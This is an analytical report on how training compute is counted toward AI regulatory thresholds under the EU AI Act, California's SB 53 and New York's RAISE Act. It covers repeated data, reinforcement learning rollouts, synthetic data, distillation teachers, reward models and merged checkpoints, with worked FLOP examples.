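| K2-Horizon-375B-A23B | 23 billion | 72 trillion |

If Moonshot AI had trained Kimi K3 on the same 15.5 trillion tokens as Kimi K2, the formula would give 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. With the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, it would give 2.1 × 10^25, about twice the threshold.

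## Which tokens count?

In the formula 6ND, D is the number of training tokens, which can mean the tokens in the dataset, the tokens the model processes, or the tokens whose predictions the developer scores. Only the number processed reflects the operations the chips perform, because a token takes the same arithmetic every time the model processes it. The other two numbers can be much smaller.

### Repeated data

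Developers often train a model on the same text more than once. Model G, one of the European Commission's eight examples, has 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 164 passes through a dataset of 61 billion tokens.

- Tokens processed: 6 × 2.6 × 10^9 × (61 × 10^9 × 164) = 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP
- Tokens in the dataset: 6 × 2.6 × 10^9 × 61 × 10^9 = 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP

The first figure is above the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models, and the second is less than a hundredth of it.

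In its example, the Commission counted all 164 passes, or about 10 trillion tokens. It defines D as the total number of tokens "used for training", which could also mean the size of the dataset, but the example shows that D includes repeated passes. Erben and colleagues also define D as the tokens processed. California and New York don't use the formula, but their laws are based on the number of operations, and every pass adds the same number.

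Few large models are trained on the same data close to 164 times. More commonly, a developer repeats only its best material. Suppose a dataset has 12 trillion tokens, and training uses 1 trillion of them four times and the rest once, for a total of 15 trillion. Using the dataset's size instead lowers the count by 20%. The true amount is then 25% above the reported one, which is within the Commission's 30% margin, but a developer that knows about the repeats still can't call the lower figure its best judgement.

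### Padding, prompts, images and restarts

| Case | Reading that lowers the count | Do the EU rules settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | Leave out the blank tokens | No, but the general rule supports this reading |
| Prompts in fine-tuning | Count only the answers | Yes, in effect: prompts count |
| Images and sound | Count only the text | Yes, in effect: they count |
| Extension to longer texts | Count only the main pre-training phase | Yes: the extension counts |
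| Restarts from a checkpoint | Count each stretch of data once | No, but the general rule supports this reading |

California and New York count fine-tuning and other material modifications, which should include training a model to handle longer texts. Neither state has a rule on the other cases.

The texts in a batch have different lengths, and simple training software extends the shorter ones to the length of the longest with blank tokens, called padding. If a batch has texts of 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 4,000 tokens, the chips process 16,000 tokens, of which 7,000 are real. Packing short texts together avoids most of this waste. A developer that pads has a good argument for counting only the real tokens, just as it can leave out empty places in experts. Its hardware-based count may then be much higher than its architecture-based one.

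In fine-tuning, developers usually show the model a prompt and an answer but score only its predictions of the answer. Each prompt token still takes nearly the full six operations per parameter, because the answer depends on the prompt through attention and the backward pass must also go through the prompt's tokens. With prompts of 3,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, counting only the answers would give about a quarter of the right amount. The Commission's general method counts all the operations in each full pass, including those for the prompt.

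This error hardly matters if fine-tuning is a small part of training. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1% of its pre-training compute. The error matters more for models trained to use software tools, which may process far more text, such as files and search results, than they generate.

Models that take in images usually cut each image into patches. A smaller network, the encoder, processes the patches and often merges them into fewer tokens for the language model. Suppose a developer trains both an encoder with 1 billion parameters and a language model with 30 billion parameters, and the encoder turns 4,000 patches into 1,000 tokens for the language model.

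- Encoder: 6 × 10^9 × 4,000 = 2.4 × 10^13 FLOP
- Language model: 6 × 3 × 10^10 × 1,000 = 1.8 × 10^14 FLOP

Leaving out the encoder lowers the compute counted for each image by 12%. Leaving out image tokens altogether causes a much larger error. If they made up 40% of the tokens that the language model processed, the true compute would be at least 67% higher than reported. The Commission offers its short formula only for language models, so the developer of a mixed model has to work out the operations for each part. Erben and colleagues would add up the compute for all the parts, whether the developer trains them together or separately.

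A published token count may cover only the main phase of pre-training. For example, DeepSeek-V3's count of 14.8 trillion tokens excludes the training that extended the model to longer texts, which took 4% of the total chip-hours. This training updates the model's parameters, so it counts under both European definitions.

Restarts cause a smaller ambiguity. When the model's error suddenly jumps, developers sometimes deliberately go back to a checkpoint and skip the data that seems to have caused the problem. A developer that takes D, the number of training tokens, from the finished model's position in the data leaves out the abandoned steps, which is as defensible as subtracting steps lost in a breakdown.

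### What a reinforcement learning token costs

In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own training text. It receives a prompt, such as a maths problem, and generates several answers, called rollouts. A program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about 2N operations, while training on it takes the usual 6N. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that the forward pass happens twice because one program generates the answer and the training program then has to process it again. The total is 8N per token, the same figure as in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026).

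Some methods also run each answer through a reference model, usually a frozen copy that keeps the trained model from changing too much. According to *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), this adds another 2N, for a total of 10N. Each extra training pass on the same rollout adds 6N.

Researchers differ on how to count prompts. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* counts 8N for every prompt and answer token. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) counts generation compute only for the answer, but training compute for both the prompt and the answer. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 3,000, the first method gives 32,000N and the second 30,000N. Ignoring the prompt gives 24,000N. The relative differences shrink as answers get longer.

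Discarded rollouts have a larger effect. If every answer to a problem gets the same score, the model learns nothing from comparing them, so developers often drop the whole group after using compute to generate it. The table shows the compute used per token kept, assuming that kept and discarded rollouts are equally long.

| Rollouts kept | Generation | Training | Total | Total ÷ training alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
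| All | 2N | 6N | 8N | 1.3 |
| One in two | 4N | 6N | 10N | 1.7 |
| One in four | 8N | 6N | 14N | 2.3 |
| One in ten | 20N | 6N | 26N | 4.3 |

Generation can account for nearly all of the compute. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It searched through many possible continuations before each move, which took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move. Training on each move took about 10^11 FLOP. Counting only the training step would have left out 99.8% of the compute.

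Reinforcement learning can also take place during pre-training, where a token count is easy to misread. *RLP* (2025) describes one such method, which uses 170 million tokens of input text. To compare it fairly with ordinary pre-training, the researchers add the tokens processed in rollouts to that number.

### Do the laws count generation?

The Commission's annex does not mention reinforcement learning or rollouts. The best reading is that both kept and discarded rollouts count toward the 10^25 threshold, because the general rule covers all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and developers have to generate rollouts before they can choose which to keep.

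The Commission's rule on private synthetic data supports the same conclusion. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the generation of all 100, because it needed them all to find those 10. The same reasoning applies to choosing among rollouts, which are also text that a model generates for training. Counting every rollout gives 14N for a developer that keeps one in four.

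A developer that wanted a lower figure could make several arguments:

- Rollouts are part of the training method, so they are not "synthetic data". Even if this is right, the general rule still covers them.
- Discarded rollouts are failed experiments in generating data, which the Commission excludes. But that exclusion is for work that helps only through lessons learned by people. Here, software selects the answers as a routine part of training.
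- The developer has published its rollouts, and the Commission excludes synthetic data that is publicly accessible. This fits the wording better than the purpose. The Commission's reason is that such data may be indistinguishable from other public data, but a developer knows which text its own model generated.

Erben and colleagues would count generation when it depends on the model's current state, such as in reinforcement learning loops. However, they would also let developers exclude outputs that never feed into a parameter update. That could remove discarded rollouts and lower the figure from 14N to 8N, contrary to the Commission's example of the 100 samples.

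It is less clear whether generation counts toward the 10^23 threshold, which covers only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". Generating an answer doesn't change any parameters, but the update can't happen without it. Erben and colleagues use nearly the same phrase and include generation. The Commission does not explain what "directly" covers, so a developer could defend using 6N, at least until the Commission clarifies the point.

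The Commission's general formula makes matters worse because it doesn't match the accompanying text. In the text, the Commission multiplies the number of full passes, each forward and backward, by the operations in a full pass. This excludes generation, which has no backward pass. In the formula, the Commission multiplies the number of *forward* passes by the operations in a full pass. Read literally, the formula counts 6N operations for generating a token instead of 2N. A developer that keeps one rollout in four makes five forward passes for each token kept, four to generate and one to train, so the formula would give 30N operations per token kept.

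Suppose a developer uses 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train a model with 100 billion parameters. The developer then generates 8 trillion tokens of rollouts and trains on 2 trillion of them.

| What the developer counts | Per kept token | Reinforcement learning (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training step only | 6N | 1.2 × 10^24 | 9.2 × 10^24 |
| Training and generation of kept rollouts | 8N | 1.6 × 10^24 | 9.6 × 10^24 |
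| Training and generation of all rollouts | 14N | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.08 × 10^25 |
| Every forward pass, charged as a full pass | 30N | 6.0 × 10^24 | 1.40 × 10^25 |

The model's training compute exceeds the 10^25 threshold only if the developer counts the discarded rollouts. The third row is correct because the fourth includes backward passes that never took place.

California's SB 53 counts "computing for" reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning requires generating rollouts, so the ordinary meaning of this phrase includes the compute used to generate them, whether or not the developer keeps the results. A developer could still argue that only the parameter updates train the model, and neither California nor New York has an example like the Commission's that addresses this argument.

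### How much compute goes to reinforcement learning?

According to Epoch AI, pre-training took 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, so it made little difference how developers counted the rest. The share used outside pre-training has since grown, though most figures for closed models are estimates by outsiders.

Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model from 2024, probably used less than 10% as much compute for reasoning training as for pre-training. It estimates that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero used a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Epoch AI also estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total.

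That growth has limits. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training, which it could not readily scale up at the time to match GPT-4.5's total training compute.

The share still varies widely across published runs. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes one reinforcement learning run of 100,000 chip-hours on a model with only 8 billion parameters. Olmo 3, an open model family, used much less at a similar size. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) lists Olmo 3's chip-hours by stage.

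| Olmo 3 model | Shared base (chip-hours) | Later post-training (chip-hours) | Later share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Think | 246,513 | 10,046 | 3.9% |
| 32B Think | 1,120,912 | 96,561 | 7.9% |
| 32B Instruct | 1,120,912 | 7,128 | 0.6% |

The Think models are the reasoning versions. Generating rollouts took 87% of the energy used in the 32B Think model's later post-training. The rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the training chips spent about 75% of their time waiting for rollouts to finish.

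The share is far smaller in operations than in chip-hours. The 32B Think model trained on about 18.7 billion tokens in reinforcement learning, which took 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP at 8N FLOP per token. Training the base model took about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP if the chips ran at 30% utilisation. On that assumption, reinforcement learning used around 0.4% as many operations as base training, although the later post-training took almost 9% as many chip-hours. Discarded rollouts would raise this share of operations, but even at 14N per token it would be only 0.7%.

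Chips generate tokens slowly because they spend much of the time moving data from memory. *What Transfers from Judging Grasps?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found that reinforcement learning took a larger share of the time than of the operations. When Epoch AI converts operations into costs, it assumes 5% to 20% utilisation for reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% for pre-training.

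A developer that applied its pre-training utilisation to all its chip-hours would therefore report too much compute. For the 32B Think model's later post-training, assuming 30% utilisation gives 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP, about 21 times the estimate from tokens. The Commission allows a different method for each part of a run, so a developer can instead estimate the compute for reinforcement learning from token counts. This is also more accurate, provided the developer's records include every token generated, not only those it trained on.

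The next table shows how far the true total exceeds the reported one if a developer counts only the training step. The first column is reinforcement learning's share of the true total.

| Reinforcement learning's share of operations | All rollouts kept | One in four kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 3% | 6% |
| 20% | 5% | 13% |
| 50% | 14% | 40% |
| 75% | 23% | 75% |

If a developer keeps one rollout in four, the omission exceeds the Commission's 30% margin once reinforcement learning passes about 40% of total operations. The omission also lowers reinforcement learning's apparent share. A run that used 20% of its operations for reinforcement learning would appear to have used about 10%.

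When a model is close to a threshold, leaving out a small share of its compute can keep the reported total below it. Under the short formula, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training is about 3% short of 10^25, so reinforcement learning that used that much compute would bring the total to the threshold. If DeepSeek kept one rollout in four and counted only the training step, reinforcement learning could use compute equal to about 7% of the threshold before the reported total reached it.

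## Do synthetic data, teacher models and earlier checkpoints count?

Under the EU's 10^25 threshold, a developer counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data and to train any existing weights (parameters) that it builds on. It can leave out the compute used to train teacher and reward models and to run failed experiments. The count can differ severalfold depending on how the developer transfers what one model has learned to another.

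### The EU's list

The European Commission illustrates its general rule, which covers all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with examples on each side. A developer should include:

- the forward passes that generate private synthetic data, including samples it discards
- the training of models whose weights it merges or averages into the new model
- the training of existing weights that it uses as a starting point

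It need not include:

- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave)
- compute that helps only through lessons people learn, such as exploratory research and failed experiments in generating data
- the training of "parent" models used in distillation, usually called teachers
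- the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score answers, and value functions, which predict those scores
- recomputed activations

The list applies only to the 10^25 threshold. The narrower definition for the 10^23 threshold leaves out ordinary synthetic data.

### Four positions

The table compares the Commission's rules with three proposals. Some entries follow from a proposal's general principle and not from an explicit statement.

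| Item | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private synthetic data | Counts | Excluded if reusable | Not addressed | Counts |
| Public synthetic data | Excluded | Excluded if reusable | Not addressed | Excluded if others released it |
| Training a teacher | Excluded | Excluded | Not addressed | Counts |
| Running a teacher | Not named, but probably counts | Counts | Not addressed | Counts |
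| Training a reward model | Excluded | Counts only if the two models train each other | Not addressed | Counts |
| Merged weights | Count | Count, with a shared base counted once | Count if trained further together | Count |
| Discarded branches | Excluded if only people learn from them | Excluded | Excluded | Count |
| Evaluations | Excluded | Excluded | Not addressed | Count, unless they only reduce risks |
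| Training done only for safety | Counts | Counts | Not addressed | Excluded |
| Another company's open weights | Count | Count | Count if trained further together | Excluded |

Casper and colleagues would count nearly all the compute a developer uses, because developers have a reason to move compute into any exempt activity. They exempt resources that others have released openly, because the compute behind these is often impossible to trace and anyone can already use them. They also exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the count doesn't discourage it.

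Erben and colleagues oppose a safety exemption because safety training can also make a model more capable, and the two effects are hard to separate. They would count a computation if it updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

Ordinary synthetic data fails both of their tests. A developer can generate it once and train any number of models on it, as with text written by people. Erben and colleagues add that it is difficult to tell how much of a dataset is synthetic or which model produced it, and they don't want to treat a company that generates its own data differently from one that buys it. But they acknowledge that the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities that count, and the Commission followed the recitals.

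### How much compute does synthetic data take?

Generating a token takes two operations per active parameter of the generator, and training on it takes six per active parameter of the model being trained. The extra compute for synthetic data therefore depends on the size of the generator and the share of its output that the developer keeps.

The shorter of the invented runs described earlier trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, using 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose 2 trillion of those tokens are private synthetic data, each used once.

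| Generator's active parameters | Samples kept | Generation (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | All | 4.0 × 10^23 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 100 billion | One in four | 1.6 × 10^24 | 7.6 × 10^24 |
| 400 billion | All | 1.6 × 10^24 | 7.6 × 10^24 |
| 400 billion | One in four | 6.4 × 10^24 | 1.24 × 10^25 |

In the last row, generation takes more compute than training and puts the model above the threshold. These figures leave out the generator's prompts, which can be long. A generator that rewrites 1,000-token web pages into 500-token texts processes three tokens for every one it produces.

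The best-known published case is phi-4, a Microsoft model trained largely on synthetic data. Epoch AI estimates that generating this data with OpenAI's larger GPT-4o made up about 25% of phi-4's pre-training compute budget, and calls this a relatively extreme example. If the 25% is a share of training and generation combined, the true total would be 33% higher than a figure that left generation out, just outside the Commission's 30% margin. If it is relative to training alone, the true total would be 25% higher, which is within the margin.

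The Commission's rule applies even when another company's model generated the data, as GPT-4o did for Phi-4. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size, so a developer in Microsoft's position may have to guess its active parameters. A guess of 50 billion gives a quarter of the compute that a guess of 200 billion does. Casper and colleagues suggest estimating the compute from the price paid for the model's output, which would at least base the estimate on a known figure.

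Developers of newer models use generated material in ways that are harder to classify. For Kimi K2, released in 2025, Moonshot AI used models to create whole practice environments for post-training, including tools, tasks and scoring rules. Epoch AI thinks the current rules don't neatly capture this compute. The Commission's general rule should still cover it, since the environments are meant to make the model more capable.

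Developers also use models to filter their data. Running a 7-billion-parameter model over 50 trillion tokens of web text to pick out the best pages takes 7 × 10^23 FLOP, or 12% of the invented run's training compute. Filtering improves the final model, so it seems to count under the general rule, although the synthetic data rule doesn't apply because the filter generates no data. Erben and colleagues would exclude it as data preprocessing. A European developer could defend either choice until the Commission settles the point.

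Counting the compute used to generate even a modest amount of synthetic data can take a model over a threshold if it is already close. Under the short formula, the pre-training compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) is about 3% below 10^25 FLOP. Generating 3 trillion tokens of private text with a model of the same size would take enough compute to make up the difference.

### Publishing the data

A developer can exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data from its count by publishing the data. The developer in an earlier example used 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP to update its model and 1.5 × 10^24 to generate private training texts, for a total of 1.05 × 10^25. If it puts those texts online, the count falls to 9.0 × 10^24 and the model drops below the threshold.

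The Commission's reason for the exemption is that public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data. This reason doesn't apply to text that a developer generated itself. A better argument for exempting a developer's own published data is that other companies can train on it too, so it no longer gives the developer a private advantage. However, publishing the data doesn't make the developer's own model any less capable.

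The wording doesn't specify when the data must become public. A developer that only plans to publish its data still has private data, and if its total training compute is above 10^25 FLOP, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. It would be safer to publish before the total reaches that threshold.

It is also unclear whether the exemption covers discarded samples. Suppose the developer kept one sample in ten and published only those. The other nine-tenths, which took 1.35 × 10^24 FLOP to generate, are still private. Under a literal reading, the exemption doesn't cover them, and the total is 1.035 × 10^25 FLOP, still above the threshold. The developer could reply that it generated all the samples to produce a public dataset. That reply is weak, because the Commission counts discarded samples on the ground that they were necessary for finding the good ones.

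A developer can lawfully lower the count by publishing the whole dataset, but if it published only a small extract, describing the whole dataset as public would be false.

Casper and colleagues would close most of this gap by exempting only pre-existing open resources that the developer obtained from others. They suggest that regulators could still count a developer's own releases from, for example, the six months before it began work on the model.

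### Running a teacher

In the usual form of distillation, the teacher processes the training text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The student learns to match these probabilities, which contain more information than the single token that came next.

The Commission excludes the compute used "to train" a teacher. Running the finished teacher over the student's data is not part of that training, and it contributes to the student's capabilities, so the general rule appears to include it. The synthetic data rule also suggests this, because the teacher's forward passes would count if it generated private text for the student, and producing probabilities takes the same forward passes.

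These passes can take more compute than training the student. Running the teacher takes two operations per teacher parameter for each token, and training the student takes six per student parameter:

running the teacher ÷ training the student = teacher's parameters ÷ (3 × student's parameters)

Suppose a student has 50 billion active parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens, all of which the teacher also processes. If the teacher is three times as large as the student, including its compute doubles the total.

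| Teacher's active parameters | Student's training (FLOP) | Running the teacher (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 6.0 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 8.0 × 10^24 |
| 150 billion | 6.0 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 500 billion | 6.0 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 |

If the teacher has more than 90% as many active parameters as the student, leaving out its passes omits more compute than the 30% margin allows. This is true of nearly every case where a large model teaches a smaller one on all of the smaller model's training data.

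A developer that wanted the lower figure could argue that the Commission meant to exempt the teacher's whole contribution, though the annex doesn't say so, and its exemption for reward models also covers only their training. But since the annex doesn't mention a teacher's forward passes, a developer that excluded them and documented the decision would have a reasonable defence against a charge of negligence.

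Erben and colleagues would count the passes, though their test doesn't clearly support this. They give a teacher's probabilities as an example of inputs that depend on the student's current state. But if the text is fixed in advance, those probabilities don't depend on what the student has learned, so the developer can store them and reuse them for other students. The test fits better when the student writes the text and the teacher assesses it, because the text then changes as the student improves.

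It is unclear how to count compute in two further cases. In codistillation, the teacher and the student train at the same time, so a single forward pass can serve both. Epoch AI notes that Meta used this method for Llama 4 Maverick, a 2025 model that learned from the larger Llama 4 Behemoth. The developer could assign the shared passes to the teacher's training, which is exempt. In the second case, a developer stores a teacher's probabilities and trains three students on them. It could count the passes that produced those probabilities in full for each student or divide them equally among the three.

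### Training a teacher

The Commission doesn't explain why it excludes the teacher's training. One reason, according to Erben and colleagues, is that nobody can reliably measure how much of a student's ability comes from the compute used to train its teacher. Another is that one teacher can have many students, so adding its full training compute to each student's total would count the same operations repeatedly.

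The case for including the teacher's compute is that students can be very capable for the compute used to train them. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. *AI Insights Model Distillation*, a UK government explainer, gives a typical saving of 80% to 95% relative to large frontier models, though the figure may partly refer to the cost of running the models. If the same saving applied to training, the students of a 10^26 FLOP teacher would take between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so some would fall below the European threshold.

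Casper and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3 as their main example of this loophole. The model learned some of its skills from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, but DeepSeek's reported development cost of less than $6 million didn't include the cost of R1. They conclude that the true cost was much higher.

The omitted compute is probably smaller than they suggest, because DeepSeek built R1 on the base version of DeepSeek-V3. Most of the compute used to train the teacher is therefore already in the student's count. The count leaves out R1's reinforcement learning. If that took a fifth as much compute as pre-training, as Epoch AI estimates for the related R1-Zero, including it would raise DeepSeek-V3's count from 3.3 × 10^24 to about 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The model would still be well below the European threshold.

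The exclusion matters more when the teacher is a much larger, separate model that the developer never releases. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research and development before they reach the market. A developer could argue that this exception covers an unreleased teacher trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and sell students that are each below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission would then have to designate the students based on their capabilities.

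### When the student starts from the teacher's weights

Developers can make a student model by removing layers from the teacher and then using distillation to recover the lost performance. Because the student starts from existing weights, the Commission counts the compute used to train those weights.

Suppose the teacher took 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and distillation takes another 8.0 × 10^24, including the teacher's forward passes.

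- Student starts from random weights: 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP
- Student starts from some of the teacher's weights: 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The two students might perform equally well, but only the second is above the threshold. To stay below it, a developer can start from random weights, which usually means training the student for longer. The lower figure is accurate because the developer actually made the model differently.

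The Commission adds that the exclusion for teachers applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". A model can be its own teacher, for example when it learns from an earlier version of itself. The phrase can't mean that a developer may exclude the model's own earlier training, though it might be read that way alone, because the same annex requires developers to include all compute that directly contributed to updating the model's parameters. The phrase makes sense if it covers only a teacher's training that isn't already part of the student's.

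### New York's distillation clause

According to Cooley, New York's original RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, treated any model derived through knowledge distillation from a frontier model as a frontier model too. The law applied only to developers that had spent more than $5 million on compute for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total, so it didn't cover small companies experimenting with distillation.

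Under that clause, a student model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP from a teacher trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would have been a frontier model. The estimation method wouldn't have affected this, because the clause depended on how the developer made the student.

The clause would have led to disputes about what counts as distillation. Epoch AI, for instance, uses "distillation" for training on a teacher model's probabilities and "synthetic data" for training on text that another model wrote. Under that definition, a developer could have avoided the clause by training its student model only on the teacher's written answers. A broader definition might have covered any model trained on web pages that happened to contain a frontier model's output.

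The amendment of 27 March 2026 removed the clause, a change Cooley describes as following California's approach. A student model now counts as a frontier model only if its own training compute exceeds 10^26 operations. The developer still has duties for a teacher model above that threshold, but doesn't have to publish a transparency report when it deploys a student below the threshold.

### Reward models and value functions

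The Commission's exclusion for reward models also covers only their training. Running a reward model to score rollouts helps determine how the main model's parameters change, so it should count under the general rule.

In the earlier reinforcement learning example, a developer generated 8 trillion tokens of rollouts with a 100-billion-parameter model and trained on 2 trillion of them, for a total of 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP including pre-training. If a reward model of the same size scored every rollout, its forward passes would add 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, raising the total to 1.24 × 10^25. Checking the answers with a simple program instead, which is possible for many maths problems, would add almost nothing.

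A value function usually trains alongside the main model. If it were the same size as the main model and trained on the same 2 trillion tokens, its training would take 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer could exclude this compute from its reported total. Erben and colleagues would probably count it, because they include both models' training when each depends on the other. Their example is a pair of image models, one that creates pictures and one that learns to detect fakes.

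Some developers build the value function into the main model, so the two share most of their parameters. The Commission's exclusion applies even if the auxiliary model "coincides with" the main one, but updates to the shared parameters also train the main model. The developer should count those updates and exclude only the operations that train the value function's separate parameters.

Some auxiliary models add too little compute to matter. Erben and colleagues examined Tülu 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In one stage, the model learned to prefer better answers while a frozen reference copy also processed each answer. The whole stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, and the reference copy accounted for a quarter of that. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 80,000 times as much compute as the whole stage. The stage still raised the model's average benchmark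 score from 58.2 to 61.2.

Developers may be putting more effort into reward models. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI didn't disclose how much compute it used for them.

### Evaluations and discarded runs

Evaluations are exempt only if they are "purely diagnostic". If a developer trains the model on transcripts from red-teaming, those transcripts become private synthetic data, and the compute used to generate them counts.

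It is harder to decide whether discarded training runs count. Suppose a developer trains five versions of a model with different settings, using 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP for each, and releases the one that performs best. The total is 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP if it includes only the released version and 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP if it includes all five.

If a developer trains five models and keeps the best, the Frontier Model Forum would exclude the other four. Casper and colleagues would include them, and they mention training several models and choosing the best as a way to hide compute. The Commission's position is unclear. It excludes work that helps only through lessons people learn, and a developer could describe the four runs as experiments that taught its staff which settings work. But the Commission also counts all 100 samples when a developer keeps only the best 10, and choosing the best of five models is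 the same kind of selection.

The developer's argument is stronger if its staff compared the runs and drew conclusions from them than if software launched many runs and automatically kept the one that scored highest. Few companies would train five full-size models and discard four, but repeating a shorter stage, such as reinforcement learning, takes much less compute. If the developer later averages a discarded version into the final model, the compute used to train that version counts.

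### Adding up merged models

When a developer merges models that share a base, it should count the base's training compute only once. If it trains a base with 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP, makes three specialised versions with another 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP each, and averages their weights, the merged model's training compute is 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

- Base counted once: 6.0 × 10^24 + 3 × 1.0 × 10^24 = 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP
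- Full totals of all three versions: 3 × 7.0 × 10^24 = 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The base was trained only once, so the second figure includes operations that never happened. Erben and colleagues recommend the first method. The Commission requires developers to include the compute used to train the combined weights, which also fits the first method. Averaging checkpoints from a single run adds almost no compute, because each checkpoint's training is already part of the next one's.

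Developers can also use several trained models as the experts in a new mixture-of-experts model. Erben and colleagues consider a combination of ten models of 10^25 FLOP each. They recommend counting only the largest single model's compute, 10^25 FLOP, rather than the total of 10^26 FLOP, because the combination mainly draws on abilities that the separate models already have.

This is hard to reconcile with their advice on averaging, which is to add up each model's unique compute. The same ten models would count as 10^26 if the developer averaged their weights but 10^25 if it made them into experts, even though existing training becomes part of a new set of parameters in both cases.

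Erben and colleagues warn that developers could use the maximum rule to hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. For example, combining a model of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP with nine of 9.0 × 10^24 gives 9.5 × 10^24 under the maximum rule but 9.1 × 10^25 if all ten are summed. Any joint training afterwards would add to either figure. Erben and colleagues had seen no evidence that this practice would become common, and would reconsider the rule if it did.

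A European developer can't rely on the maximum rule, because the Commission counts the compute used to train existing weights, whether the developer merges them or uses them as a starting point. The Frontier Model Forum also adds up all the compute if the developer trains the combined model further. The threshold is based on operations, and the sum is the number of operations that went into the weights, though it probably overstates how capable the resulting model is. Erben and colleagues also worry that counting merged models in full could discourage a useful technique.

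If a system only sends each question to one of several separate models, without changing their parameters, each model keeps its own count.

### Starting from an earlier checkpoint

In the European count, an updated model's total includes the compute used to train the earlier checkpoint, even if the update has a new name, because its weights are built on the earlier ones. If a developer trains a model with 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP and later continues from the final checkpoint with another 2.0 × 10^24, the updated model's total is 1.1 × 10^25. The European Commission's 2025 draft treated an update as a distinct model if it used more than roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP, for the duties of all providers, or roughly 3 × 10^24, for the extra duties on systemic risk. This update would have created a distinct model for the general duties but probably only a new version of the same model for the systemic-risk duties,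 and the earlier training would count in both cases.

The same rule applies to weights from another company, but using them doesn't automatically make a company responsible for the whole model. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the company takes on a provider's duties only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Meeting the one-third test described earlier indicates such an effect. Tülu 405B, for example, inherits about 4 × 10^25 FLOP from Llama, but the preference training described above used far less than a third of that.

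California's SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later adds 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the result is a frontier model under the law.

When a model has been updated more than once, a developer might try to count only the original run and the latest update. Suppose the original run took 5 × 10^25 operations and two successive updates took 3 × 10^25 each. Leaving out the first update gives a total of 8 × 10^25, while including both gives 1.1 × 10^26. Counting both is the better reading, because the law covers "any subsequent" modification.

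The wording is less clear about merged models, because it refers to one original run and one preceding model. A developer that combined two models trained with 6 × 10^25 operations each could argue that only one of them is the preceding model. Teacher models and synthetic data don't appear in the wording, but a student that starts from its teacher's weights looks like a modification of a preceding model, so the teacher's compute would count toward the student's total. New York uses nearly the same definition, so the same arguments apply there.

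SB 53 also has a gap when two companies each do part of a model's training. Suppose one company trains an open model with 8 × 10^25 operations, and an unrelated company adds 3 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which exceeds the law's threshold of 10^26. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, and neither company has done so by itself. On that reading, neither company is a frontier developer, even though the model is a frontier model.

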